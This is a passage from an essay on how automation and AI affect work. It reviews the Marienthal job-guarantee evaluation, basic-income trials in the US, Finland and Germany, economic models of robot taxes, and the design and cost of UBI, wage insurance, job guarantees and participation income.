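Marienthal, the Austrian village where Jahoda studied the unemployed in the 1930s, is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a job to every resident of the municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner helped to design the programme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

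Participants trained for up to eight weeks and then took a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or, more often, one at a new social enterprise that did carpentry, sewing, gardening and renovation. The jobs paid at least the minimum wage for the occupation, about €1,500 a month for full-time work. Staff fitted the jobs to people's health, hours and interests. A 60-year-old who had made more than 600 applications in three years went to work on the local museum's archive. Nobody had to take a job, but everyone who was offered one after the training accepted.

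All 62 people eligible at the start would eventually join the programme, so the researchers randomized only the order in which they joined. They paired people of similar age, health, education and employment history, and drew lots to decide who in each pair would go first. The second group started four months after the first. In February 2021, the researchers surveyed both groups, when the first had been in work for about two months and the second had just begun training. They also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns without a job guarantee, both at that time and a year later.

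Average income was €1,280 a month in the first group and €888 in the second. Well-being was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58. The first group also scored 0.11 higher on an index of what Jahoda thought jobs provide, money included. The index averages six parts:

| Part of the index | Gain on a scale from 0 to 1 | Could easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Less financial strain | 0.20 | No |
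| Social recognition | 0.14 | No |
| Regular activity | 0.11 | Borderline |
| Social interaction | 0.09 | Yes |
| Collective purpose | 0.06 | Yes |
| Time structure | 0.05 | Yes |

In their conclusion, Kasy and Lehner count time structure and collective purpose among the programme's large benefits, but their own figures don't bear this out. With only 43 people answering these questions, modest effects are hard to detect, so the programme may still have helped with both. Recognition is on firmer ground. Anxiety and depression did not clearly improve, unlike in the refugee camp. (These figures cover everyone in the first group, whose members had spent only about half their days since October in employment. Kasy and Lehner estimate that the effects of actually having a job would be roughly double, if the programme worked only through employment.)

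Kasy and Lehner acknowledge that the trial cannot separate the effect of the job from the effect of the pay. They think an extra €390 a month is unlikely to explain such large effects. But €390 is 44% of what the second group had to live on, and relief from financial strain alone accounts for nearly a third of the rise in the index.

The comparison with the other towns is better evidence that money was not the whole explanation. In 2021, people in the first group had about €390 a month more than the unemployed in those towns and scored 0.12 higher on the index. By 2022, the income gap between all the participants and the other towns had shrunk to about €140, but the gap on the index was 0.13. If money were the whole explanation, the gap on the index should have shrunk too. The evidence is not conclusive, because only about a third of the people contacted in the other towns replied, and the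 participants still felt more secure financially.

Besides wages and work, participants got trainers and social workers. They could also turn down a job without losing their benefits, which other unemployed Austrians risk if they refuse a suitable offer. Even before starting work, people in the second group rated their social status higher than the unemployed in the other towns did, perhaps because they were pleased that somebody had a plan for them. The first survey also took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, when people without a job had few other places to go.

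### Three trials of cash without work

Trials of unconditional cash give people money and measure how their work changes. One of the largest began in Texas and Illinois in 2020. OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of about 2,000 people $50 a month. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026), written for a network that promotes basic income, summarises the results. Recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group. Their physical health did not significantly improve, and some gains in well-being faded after the first year.

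An hour and a third a week is about 70 hours a year, or less than two full-time weeks. If recipients earned $15 an hour, they gave up roughly $1,050 in wages, which is 9% of the $12,000 they received. That is close to the 11% of their prizes that lottery winners use to work less. Recipients spent much of the freed time on leisure and did not, on average, move into better jobs. This weakens the argument that a secure income lets people hold out for better work, though three years may be too short to see careers change.

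Finland's trial in 2017 and 2018 changed the conditions attached to people's money more than the amount. Kela, the national social insurance institution, picked 2,000 unemployed people at random and paid them €560 a month, about as much as the basic unemployment benefit. They did not have to look for work, and they kept the money if they found a job. In the year from November 2017 they worked 78 days on average, six more than the comparison group. That small gain is hard to interpret because the government tightened the rules on ordinary unemployment benefits at the start of 2018. In interviews, some recipients said the money had made it easier to start a business or look after relatives.

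The Finnish recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the comparison group, and reported less depression and mental strain. The difference in life satisfaction is about as large as the gain long-term unemployed Germans made by retiring, which Hetschko and his co-authors attribute to escaping the social norm to work. That norm still applied to the Finns, but the benefits office had stopped checking on them, so relief from such checks may explain more of the German gain than they allowed. The Finnish figures are uncertain, however, because only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the survey. It took place once, towards the end of the trial, so it cannot show whether recipients had been happier from the start or whether the gain lasted.

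The German pilot, whose results appeared in 2025, gave €1,200 a month for three years to 122 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and had middling incomes. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen raised the money, and the research institute DIW Berlin led the evaluation. Recipients kept working about 40 hours a week, the same as the comparison group. They were more likely to change jobs or take up further study, and were more satisfied with their work. Their life satisfaction and mental health also improved. The recipients were a select group, since they had applied to take part and most already had steady jobs. Their circumstances could explain why job choice improved in this trial but not in the American one. A young single person with a salary and an extra €1,200 a month is in a good position to quit a bad job and look for a better one, whereas a low-paid American parent may need the money for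 rent.

### The trial nobody has run

The cash trials are good evidence that few people stop working when they receive extra money for a few years. They are much weaker evidence about living without a job. An American who cuts her week from 38 hours to 36.6 still has her colleagues, her timetable and an occupation. If her mood improves, the money has helped someone who is still employed. That improvement may fade because she gets used to the money, so its fading would not show that she needs a job more than an income.

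Most recipients also had good reason to keep working, because the payments were temporary. Someone who quit at 30 for a three-year payment would be looking for another job at 33, with a gap in their record to explain. Each trial also paid people whose neighbours mostly received nothing, so the norm to work stayed as strong as before. A permanent income for a whole town might lead more people to leave their jobs, and those who did would know more people who were also out of work.

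The work experiments come closer to measuring what a job adds. But one took place where there was little else to do, and the other raised people's incomes as well as giving them jobs. Marienthal would have been a good place to separate the effect of the job from that of the extra income. Paying another 31 people €1,280 a month for three years, with no job attached, would have cost about €1.4 million, compared with the programme's budget of €7.4 million. A full trial would need several hundred people and would have to let some of them combine the payment with voluntary work they choose.

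Even then, the people at home would be living in a country that still had jobs. Some would take one, as the Finns and Germans did, and those who missed working would be the most likely to go back. The researchers would then lose the people they most needed to follow, because those people would have to stay at home if automation had removed the jobs.

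## Whether to slow automation in order to keep jobs

Companies will decide whether to automate their call centres long before anyone runs such a trial, so governments have to act on weaker evidence. The case for slowing automation in order to keep jobs has four premises:

1. Jobs give people valuable things besides income.
2. Automation takes those things away.
3. Compensation cannot replace them.
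4. Slowing automation would preserve them at an acceptable cost.

Someone who thinks jobs matter only for their pay will reject this argument, but may still want to slow automation if the people who lose their jobs are unlikely to get the money.

### When only the income matters

If automating a call-centre agent's job saves a phone company more than she would need to be paid to be content at home, compensating her can leave everyone better off, and blocking the change would waste money. But few employers pay such compensation, and governments find it hard to pay it in their place.

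*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) works out what a government should do if it can redistribute only through an income tax. If the government could pay each person exactly what automation had cost them, the best tax on robots would be zero. Firms would use whatever methods produced the most, and the government would share out the proceeds. But an income tax depends only on what people earn, so an agent and a gardener who both earn $36,000 pay the same tax, even if AI threatens only the agent's wage.

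A robot tax gets round this by changing what people earn before income tax. Robots have widened the gap between high and low wages in the United States, so having slightly fewer of them would narrow it. The government could then rely less on income taxes, which discourage people from earning more. But some firms will stick with less efficient methods. The loss in efficiency is small if the tax is small, because firms give up only the robots that were barely worth buying, but it grows quickly as the tax rises.

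The best tax is therefore low. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports published estimates of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. They draw on a study of American industry between 1990 and 2007, in which each robot added in manufacturing replaced about 3.3 workers. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". At 3.7%, an AI system that costs $6,000 a year would cost $6,222, and the company would still replace the agent.

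These estimates are for industrial robots, and nobody yet knows how AI will affect the distribution of wages. But more automation would not necessarily justify a higher tax. Costinot and Werning show that the best tax can fall as machines spread, even while inequality grows, because each additional machine may do less to widen the wage gap. In an earlier version of the paper, they also found that technological progress is "always welcome" even when a government's tax tools are limited, assuming the government uses those tools well.

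*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) gives a reason to slow automation that does not depend on wanting more equality. People who lose their jobs to machines often need time to move into a new occupation, and they find it hard to borrow in the meantime. Suppose one such worker has $12,000 to live on while she retrains and expects to earn $34,000 in three years. She would borrow against that salary, but no bank will lend to her. The company that automated her job weighs profits now against profits later at the market interest rate, without accounting for how badly she needs money this year. Slower automation would give her more income now, in return for somewhat lower output later.

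In Beraja and Zorzi's model, which they fitted to American data, the best policy lengthens the half-life of automation from 16 years to 22. The tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%. Beraja and Zorzi put the overall gain at 4% in a 2022 version of the paper, so the estimate evidently depends a good deal on how they build the model.

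Paying the average displaced worker about $20,000 would help these workers as much as the tax would. If a government could pay them enough, early enough, it would not need to slow automation for their sake. Beraja and Zorzi doubt that this will happen, because the total cost would far exceed what the United States budgets to help people who lose their jobs to imports.

In the model, displaced workers can also move to other occupations. Automation affects some occupations and makes workers in the others more productive, so displaced workers mainly need time to switch. If AI took over most occupations at once, slowing automation would postpone the agent's loss without bringing her any closer to a new career.

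*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a problem that also affects firms. Laid-off workers spend less, and much of the lost business falls on firms other than the one that laid them off. Each firm ignores this effect on the others, so together they automate more than is good for their owners or their workers. In the model, higher AI productivity makes the problem worse, and falling wages only partly offset it.

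Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call the popular worry that an economy without wages would run out of customers a fallacy, since people can also spend dividends and benefits, and firms and governments buy things too. *The AI Layoff Trap* makes a narrower claim, and allows that spending by the owners of capital partly solves the problem. If laid-off workers received their old incomes, they would presumably go on spending much as before, so concern about lost spending supports compensating them at least as strongly as it supports slowing automation.

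### Who should stop working first

Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs also ask who should go on working as machines improve. They imagine a planner who divides work and income to maximize total well-being, counting everyone equally. At first they assume that people get nothing from work except what it produces. An hour of free time is then worth the same to everyone, but some people produce more in an hour of work than others. As machines produce more and labour matters less, the planner therefore has the least productive people stop working first, so someone who produces $8 an hour stops before someone who produces $80.

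Under this plan, everyone gets the same income, so the people at home are better off than the productive people who still work. Many welfare systems do the reverse and make people with low productivity work for their benefits. Korinek and Juelfs know that no government could adopt the plan as it stands, because it ignores incentives. If productive people had to work more for the same money, they would have good reason to hide their abilities.

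Next, Korinek and Juelfs allow for what people get from work besides pay. A person should now keep working as long as the value of her output plus her enjoyment of the work exceeds the value of the free time she gives up. For some people the enjoyment alone is worth more than the free time, so the planner would never move them out of work, even if machines made their output worthless.

These include people whose replacement income, in Jacobs's formula, is higher than their wage. About a quarter of the workers in Jacobs's survey seemed to be in this position, though some may only have been holding out for a better offer.

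The result supports the case against automation less than it might seem to. Someone who would work for nothing can keep working after a machine takes over her job, as long as she has another income. A carpenter with a basic income can go on making chairs even if a factory makes better ones for less, but a surgeon could not keep operating if her patients preferred the machine.

### When society should pay people to keep working

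In Korinek and Juelfs's model, a government should encourage work in two situations. One is when a person's work benefits others in ways that her employer doesn't pay for. The other is when she underestimates how much good the work does her. The right subsidy is the sum of what everyone has left out:

subsidy = benefit to others + (true benefit to the worker − benefit she perceives)

Suppose a man earns $6 an hour, which is also the value of what he produces, and values the leisure he gives up at $9 an hour. He thinks the job is worth another $1 an hour to him because he enjoys having company. In fact it is worth another $3, because it also gives him a routine he would miss. His work benefits other people by $2 an hour, perhaps because he is easier to live with when he has a job. The table also shows what happens if a cheaper machine reduces the value of his work to $3 an hour.

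| Dollars per hour | Wage of $6 | Wage of $3 |
|---|---|---|
| What he thinks he gets from working | 6 + 1 = 7 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| What he and others really get | 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 |
| Value of the leisure he gives up | 9 | 9 |
| What he thinks he gets with a subsidy of $4 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

At $6 an hour, the worker quits because he sees only $7 of benefit for $9 of lost leisure. But each hour of his work is worth $11 in all, so society is $2 better off if he stays. A subsidy of $4 an hour would keep him working. It covers the $2 of benefit to other people and the $2 by which he underestimates his own benefit, which he sees as $1 rather than $3. At $3 an hour, the work is worth only $8 in all, less than the lost leisure, so it should end, and he quits even with the subsidy.

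Without the subsidy, he would quit once his wage fell below $8, but the work is worth doing until the wage falls below $4. The subsidy therefore keeps him working longer, but not indefinitely.

Firms can automate too early because they don't count the benefits that jobs bring to other people. A worker may also accept a payout to leave her job and later regret it. A tax on machines would discourage both mistakes, but it would also protect jobs that do nobody much good. Officials could instead subsidize only the jobs that benefit other people, if they could identify them.

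Nobody knows how much one person's job affects other people, or even whether the overall effect is positive. Korinek and Juelfs cite research suggesting that losing a job disrupts families and harms children's education, and they think satisfactory jobs help keep politics stable. High employment also preserves workers' bargaining power, which protects everyone else. But commuters delay one another, and people who work long hours for status lower the relative status of others. Each additional person with a job may also strengthen the norm that people should work, which makes life miserable for those without jobs.

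People can also misjudge their own interests in both directions. Korinek and Juelfs describe a lonely person who lets the days drift by and would be happier in a job, and a hard worker who tells himself that work is critical to his happiness but would be happier spending more time with his family. By the same formula, the government should tax the hard worker's work, which few voters would accept. Korinek and Juelfs add that people disagree widely about the social benefits of work, and that letting some impose their view on others conflicts with liberal ideas of freedom.

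Korinek and Juelfs conjecture that society will eventually find better ways than jobs to provide these benefits. They note that people fare much better in retirement than in unemployment. If machines could do everything for less than it costs to keep a person alive, governments could present the end of work as a retirement humanity had earned, and build customs and institutions around it. They accept that this might take a new generation, and that governments may want to support jobs for those who want them in the meantime.

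This is a conjecture rather than a result of their model, and it is more plausible for some benefits of work than for others. Retirees and volunteers show that people can find purpose and a routine without a job. But in the refugee camps in Bangladesh, volunteering helped people much less than paid work did. If part of what people value is earning their own living, a new institution would have to offer something very like a wage.

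### Losing the best part of a job

Automation may not take away people's jobs, though those who argue that it takes away what people value in their jobs often assume that it will. *The end of work*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, points out that more people make special effects for films now than before computers could generate them. When something gets cheaper, people tend to buy more of it. A job also involves many tasks, and a machine that can draft a legal brief can't take responsibility for the case.

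Early data can't settle the question. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that occupations exposed to AI also differ from others in how much employers over-hired for them during the pandemic and how much they depend on remote work or immigrants. Any of these differences could explain a change in employment.

Some jobs may survive because customers want a person to do them. Korinek and Juelfs call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They doubt such jobs will keep most workers employed. For that to happen, customers would have to tell a human from a machine, keep preferring the human when the machine did better, and have enough money to pay for the human's work.

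But a job can also survive and become much worse. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares occupations' scores for satisfaction and meaning with how easily machines could automate them. On estimates from 2013, the most automatable jobs tended to be the least satisfying. On estimates from 2023, which account for language models, that pattern weakens or even reverses, and the exposed occupations include teaching and therapy. Different researchers made the two estimates, so their methods may explain part of the change. Exposure also means only that AI could affect some of an occupation's tasks, which for a therapist may be just the paperwork.

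*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) looks at tasks rather than whole jobs, and its findings are more worrying. The tasks most exposed to AI are disproportionately those that workers associate with creativity, happiness and freedom in how they work. The paper argues that a central risk is "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment. An illustrator whose firm keeps her on to correct machine-made pictures still has a salary, colleagues and a job title, but she no longer draws. A government that measured its success by the number of jobs saved would count her case as a success despite that loss.

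The paper treats this as a matter of design. An AI system could do the drafting and exploring faster while leaving authorship and final decisions to people. A rule that only slowed the spread of AI would not produce such systems, and the illustrator might still lose her drawing work a few years later.

### A machine that nobody uses

In *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans argues that automation can make a job less meaningful even if the employer never buys the machine. He assumes that workers value both producing something useful and knowing that it depends on them. When a machine could do the job, the work is still as useful as before, but the worker knows that it could have been done without her.

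Suppose a museum pays a translator $30,000 a year, the least she will accept to stay. She would want $34,000 for equally demanding work that made no difference to anyone, but she accepts less because visitors depend on her. A developer invents a machine that translates as well as she does and costs $32,000 a year to run, more than her salary. Once she knows about it, she feels less needed and wants $34,000 to stay. The developer can then charge the museum almost $34,000, and the museum will buy the machine.

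The developer makes nearly $2,000 a year, but the museum pays nearly $4,000 more than before for the same translations. The translator finds another job that suits her about as well as the old one did at $30,000. The developer profits because the machine has made the human translator more expensive to hire, but people are $2,000 a year worse off overall.

If wages don't adjust, the worker bears the loss instead. Suppose a contract fixes the translator's pay at $36,000 and the machine costs more than that. Her employer keeps her on, and she stays because the job is still better than her alternatives, but it is worth $4,000 a year less to her than before.

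A developer can gain by publicising a machine before licensing it. In an earlier summary of the paper, Gans distinguishes a machine's quality, which improves what people get, from its public prominence, which by itself only weakens human work. Developers may have an extra incentive to automate meaningful, lower-paid tasks, because human workers cost more once those tasks lose their meaning.

This is a theoretical argument, and nobody has measured how large the loss is, which depends on what a person values. The translator in the example loses a lot, but someone who likes her job for the company of her colleagues would lose little. Many people still enjoy chess even though computers play it far better, but nobody needs the result of a chess game.

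In Gans's model, automation can harm workers before anyone is dismissed, and employment figures do not show that harm. This gives people who want to protect jobs a new objection to automation, but the model also weakens the case for restricting it. If the government forbade the phone company to use AI, the agent would keep her pay, shifts and friends at work. Callers would need her again, but only because of the law, and she would know that they could get a quicker answer without it. If she valued being needed, the ban might not restore that.

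A permanent ban might do more if everyone believed it would last, because the machine would then no longer be a real alternative. A temporary delay would not, since everyone would know the machine was coming. To protect this kind of meaning fully, a government would have to stop people from inventing the machine, which it can't do in other countries. It would also have to give up the machine's benefits.

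### Full employment as the goal

Gene Sperling, who was a top economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, was starting an Economic Dignity Lab at Georgetown University in January 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In November, he argued in *On AI* (Sperling, 2026) that if AI destroys many jobs, policy should aim for full employment. He agrees that the public should share in the gains from AI, but he objects to plans that would simply pay everybody an equal amount, whether as a UBI, an "AI dividend" or shares in AI companies.

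He objects partly that such plans undervalue the dignity, purpose and company that people get from work. He also thinks full employment is vital to wage growth and workers' power, because employers then have to compete for staff. He worries that sending everyone money would use up the funds for creating jobs, when there is so much useful work to do in caring for people and helping them get a second chance.

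Sperling's historical model is the New Deal. In 1933, when unemployment was 24.9%, Roosevelt's aides told him that sending cheques to the unemployed could cost much less than employing them in programmes such as the Civilian Conservation Corps. The Corps had to house, feed and supervise its workers. Roosevelt chose jobs anyway, to preserve people's "self-respect" as well as their bodies. Sperling adds that people will support generous government more readily if they believe recipients are contributing what they can. He cites recent data showing that participants in the Corps lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives.

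That result suggests that a public job can do lasting good, but it does not show that the job did more than a cheque of equal value would have. Participants also spent their careers in an economy that needed workers. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, experience in a public job might not raise anyone's later pay. Sperling also cites the serious harms of long-term unemployment, but the evidence for them comes mostly from people who had lost their income too.

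His point about public opinion is stronger. He cites a poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, and he doubts that they would accept payments as a substitute for work. If voters resent the payments, the policy may not last.

However, full employment doesn't require slowing automation. Sperling wants to create new jobs to make up for those that AI destroys, so the phone company could still replace its agents as long as they had other jobs to go to. He accepts that people need jobs, but not that they need their current ones. His proposal would suit the agent if she would like working in a nursery or a care home. It would do less for someone like Scripter's trucker, who may need slower change more than a new job.

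### Steering AI towards helping workers

Governments could also try to change which machines companies build. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that AI could help people use their judgement, take on new tasks and learn skills faster, but that companies have invested too little in these uses. They blame misaligned incentives for firms and developers, technology's tendency to continue on its existing path, and an ideology that favours automation. Their nine policy directions include investment in health care and education, tax reform, stronger antitrust enforcement and intellectual property rights for workers' expertise.

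Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They distinguish five types of technology: those that make workers more productive, make capital more productive, automate tasks, help less expert people do expert work, or create new tasks. Only the last type is unambiguously pro-worker by their definition.

A tool that helps workers may still reduce the number of jobs. Suppose the phone company gives its call centre agents an AI assistant that cuts a half-hour call to five minutes. Each agent can now handle six times as many calls, and her working day may be more pleasant. But unless customers call six times as often, the company will need fewer agents. When special effects became cheaper, studios made many more of them, but few people want to call their phone company more often. A tool that let agents do something new, such as settling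 complicated disputes the company used to ignore, would be more likely to keep them all employed.

Steering has a clear advantage over slowing, since customers still get better technology and workers keep a part in producing it. It also addresses Gans's worry, because people who do work that machines can't do still know that the result depends on them. But officials have to guess which inventions will create tasks, and an AI system that assists a worker this year may be able to replace her next year. Korinek and Juelfs favour steering as long as wages remain an important source of income. If machines could eventually do every task more cheaply than people, there would be no new tasks to reserve for people.

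### What it costs to keep unneeded jobs

People who oppose protecting jobs argue that it would make everyone else pay more. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* notes that automation makes products cheaper, which is the reason for using it. A person takes about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers, while a smartphone can do about 500 billion such multiplications in that time, so arithmetic is now practically free. A law protecting the jobs of human calculators would have made almost everything that depends on arithmetic more expensive.

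Keeping a human agent in the call centre job also takes up customers' time. Suppose every call took her half an hour, as Kuttner's did, and would take the AI five minutes. In an eight-hour shift she would handle sixteen calls, and her callers would together spend six hours and forty minutes longer on the phone than they needed to. Keeping her in the job would also take up eight hours of her own day and cost the company $30,000 a year. She would have to value the job very highly to justify that.

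Korinek and Juelfs argue that it would be "wasteful" to force people to stay in unproductive jobs while machines keep improving. Defenders of jobs can fairly reply that they don't want to force anyone, since a call-centre agent who hates the work could still resign. But she can resign only if she has another income. If the government protected jobs instead of providing incomes, many people would spend their lives doing unnecessary work that they would gladly give up for the same money.

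Protecting a job costs much less when the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. Suppose an AI system cost $34,000 a year, so replacing the agent on $36,000 saved only $2,000. If she valued her job at $4,000 a year more than its pay, replacing her would destroy twice as much value as it saved. A tax of 7%, the highest rate in Beraja and Zorzi's plan, would raise the system's cost to $36,380, and the company would keep her. The same tax would raise the cost of a $6,000 system to only $6,420, and she would lose her job. A modest tax protects jobs mainly where automation brings little benefit, which is where protecting them makes most sense. But it also keeps people in jobs they would have been happy to leave.

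This protection would not last if AI kept getting cheaper. A job that costs society $2,000 a year to preserve today might cost $30,000 in five years, and the tax needed to save it would be very large. The harm from delay also depends on the product. Slightly more expensive phone calls are a nuisance, but if the machine detects cancers that doctors miss, patients would die because of the delay.

American legislators have shown little interest in slowing automation to save jobs. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* examined three years of AI bills in state legislatures and found that the labour bills mostly limit how employers use AI to monitor workers or decide whom to hire and fire.

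Employers and unions could agree on a gentler delay, in which a company keeps its existing staff until they leave or retire but hires nobody new. A 55-year-old call-centre agent could then finish her career among people she knows, and the company would still automate within a decade or so. But a 23-year-old who wanted to work there would lose that chance, and a rule that protected everyone with a job would give employers one more reason not to hire young people. The 23-year-old would need either a newly created job or an income that doesn't depend on having worked before.

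## How to design income support when work is lost

The 23-year-old would get nothing from a scheme that replaces lost wages, because she has never earned any. A 55-year-old agent who earned $36,000 a year would lose two-thirds of her income if her only support were a universal payment of $1,000 a month.

Besides a universal basic income (UBI), a wage subsidy or a job guarantee, governments can choose designs such as wage insurance and a participation income. Wage insurance ties a displaced worker's support to her former pay. A participation income, proposed by the British economist Anthony Atkinson, goes to anyone who contributes to society, whether through a job or through unpaid activities such as care and volunteering.

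### Five designs compared

A UBI of $1,000 a month would reach both women without either having to prove anything. It would help the older agent turn down a bad job for a while, especially if she had savings or a working husband, but few people could live on it alone for long. It would do little for her social standing, and she would have to fill her own weekdays.

Wage insurance usually tops up the pay of people who had to take a lower-paid job. The United States used to offer it to some workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. It covered half the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. If the agent took a job in a nursery at $28,000, she would get another $4,000 a year. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit, and found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more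 in total.

This kind of insurance pays nothing until she finds a job. A government could also replace, say, 80% of her old wage while she was out of work, as unemployment insurance does in some countries for a limited time. She would have $28,800 a year and could be choosier about her next job, but she would be at home without a timetable or colleagues. Both payments depend on the old wage, so a dismissed lawyer would get more than a dismissed cleaner.

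A wage subsidy could help the 23-year-old most. Suppose an employer must pay a trainee $30,000 but expects her to produce only $24,000 of work in her first year. A $6,000 subsidy would cover the difference, and she would get a start in work, colleagues and an answer when people ask what she does. But the government would also subsidise trainees whom employers would have hired anyway. If it paid for 100 trainees and employers would have hired 80 of them without help, each of the 20 extra jobs would cost it $30,000. Because the subsidy comes only with a job, it would also give her less power to refuse one than a UBI would.

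A job guarantee would replace the agent's wage and give her fixed hours and people to work with. If a private employer bullied her, she could leave for a public job, but she could not stop working. How much control she had at work would depend on who ran the scheme. In Marienthal, staff fitted the jobs to people's interests and let them decline without losing benefits, but another government might assign her to park work under a supervisor who timed her breaks.

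Atkinson made his proposal in "The Case for a Participation Income" (1996). People would qualify by having a job or looking for one, studying, caring for children or for elderly or disabled relatives, or doing approved voluntary work. Those who were ill or had reached pension age would also qualify. He liked basic income but thought voters would not support paying people who gave nothing in return. If the agent nursed her father, she would have an income and could fairly say she was earning it. The refugee camp experiments did not test this combination.

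The drawback is that somebody has to check what people do. Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton argued in 2007 that a strict test would require officials to monitor a wide range of informal activities, while a loose one would turn the scheme into a basic income with extra paperwork. An official can hardly verify that the agent spent twenty hours with her father last week. If she volunteered at a food bank instead, its manager would have to sign her form, which would give the manager much of a boss's power over her.

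| | UBI | Wage insurance | Wage subsidy | Job guarantee | Participation income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | A floor for everyone | Part of former pay, usually for a limited time | More pay or more jobs, but only for people in work | A full wage | A floor for those who qualify |
| Standing | Little direct effect | That of the new job, if there is one | That of a worker | Depends on whether the work is useful | Recognises carers and volunteers |
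| Daily structure | None | Only from a new job | From the job | From the job | Some, from the chosen activity |
| Control over work | Indirect, since workers can threaten to leave | Little effect | Little effect | Depends on who runs it | High, within the approved list |
| Power to refuse a job | Strong if people can live on it | Some if it covers time out of work | Weak | Can refuse a private employer, but not all work | Can refuse jobs, but not all contribution |
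| Independence from whoever pays | Depends on government | Depends on government for a time | Depends on government and an employer | Government is both payer and employer | Depends on government and on whoever certifies the activity |

None of the five makes people independent of the government, but they can be combined. A modest UBI with wage insurance on top would give the 23-year-old some money and soften the older agent's fall in income. Adding an optional public job would help whichever of them missed having somewhere to go.

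### The cost of a basic income and of guaranteed jobs

The United States has roughly 270 million adults. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost

270 million × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion a year,

which is a little under half of what the federal government now spends.

For a job guarantee, $25 an hour is the minimum wage that Ayanna Pressley, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, has proposed. Someone who worked 40 hours a week all year would earn $52,000, so ten million full-time jobs would cost

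10 million × $25 × 40 × 52 = $520 billion a year.

The UBI figure is a gross cost, and it exaggerates how much money would change hands, because most recipients would also pay towards it. Suppose the government funded a $12,000 payment to three people with a 20% tax on their earnings:

| Earnings | Extra tax | Payment | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | +$6,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 0 |
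| $90,000 | $18,000 | $12,000 | −$6,000 |

The gross cost is $36,000, but only $6,000 moves from one person to another. The gross figure also leaves out any savings from benefits that the UBI replaced. However, although the person earning $60,000 breaks even, she keeps $200 less of every extra $1,000 she earns, so she may work less. If people earned less, or if automation cut wages, a tax on earnings would raise less and the rate would have to go up.

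The job figure understates what the government would spend because it covers only wages. The *Federal Jobs Guarantee Resolution* (2024) from Ayanna Pressley's office also promises health insurance like that of federal employees, paid leave, retirement benefits, training, and help with childcare and transport. The government would have to pay for equipment and administration too. If all this added 50% to the wage bill, the total would be $780 billion. The workers would offset some of the cost by producing something, paying taxes and drawing fewer benefits.

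The figure of ten million is also an assumption. It is more than the 6.9 million Americans who were unemployed in November 2026, but other people would apply too. The call-centre agent, who earns $36,000 a year (about $17 an hour), could gain $16,000 a year by leaving for a public job before any machine replaced her. Pressley's office wants the guarantee to push private employers into raising wages. Some would raise them, but others would close or automate sooner. Thirty million public jobs would cost $1.56 trillion in wages alone.

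The UBI would cost six times as much as guaranteed jobs but reach 27 times as many people. Shared among all adults, $520 billion comes to about $160 a month each. For the same number of people and the same pay, cash is cheaper, because nobody has to supervise the recipients or buy them tools. Jobs are the better use of money only if what the workers produce and whatever they gain from having a job are together worth more than those extra costs.

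### Choices within a basic income

If income is all people need from their jobs, a payment should replace as much of their lost wages as possible. Workers in Jacobs's survey who accepted an offer to leave their jobs did so for an average of 76% of their salary. For the agent, that is about $27,000 a year. Paying every adult that much would cost about $7.3 trillion, slightly more than the whole federal budget. At today's level of production, a UBI can provide an income floor but can't replace most people's wages. That could change if AI made the country much richer.

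Paying $27,000 to ten million displaced workers would cost only $270 billion, but officials would have to decide who counted as displaced. The 23-year-old would probably not qualify, and neither would a self-employed illustrator whose customers gradually left. The payment could also discourage people from going back to work. If the agent lost all $27,000 when she took a $30,000 job, a year's work would leave her only $3,000 better off, before commuting costs. Wage insurance avoids this problem by topping up the salary from a new job.

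A payment only for displaced workers may also damage their social standing more than a UBI would. To claim it, they have to tell an official, and perhaps their neighbours, that nobody wants their work. Everyone receives a UBI, so receiving it doesn't reveal that someone has lost work. People are also already receiving it when their job ends, which matters because, as Chan and colleagues point out, the harm of losing a job begins at once. Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen, the charity behind the German basic income pilot, similarly argues for giving people a secure income before a crisis, according to Mureithi (2026) in *AI, the Future of Work*.

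A government could also give people a share in capital instead of a grant. This could help protect them against automation, because if AI companies earn more by replacing workers, their shares should pay more just when people need the money. But at a 4% annual return, a fund would need $300,000 per adult, or $81 trillion in all, to pay each adult $12,000 a year.

How much independence the shares bring depends on who controls them. If people could sell their shares, the poorest would sell first and might have nothing left ten years later. If the government held the shares for them, the payment could be nearly as easy to cut as a grant. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the state's oil dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had the power to do so.

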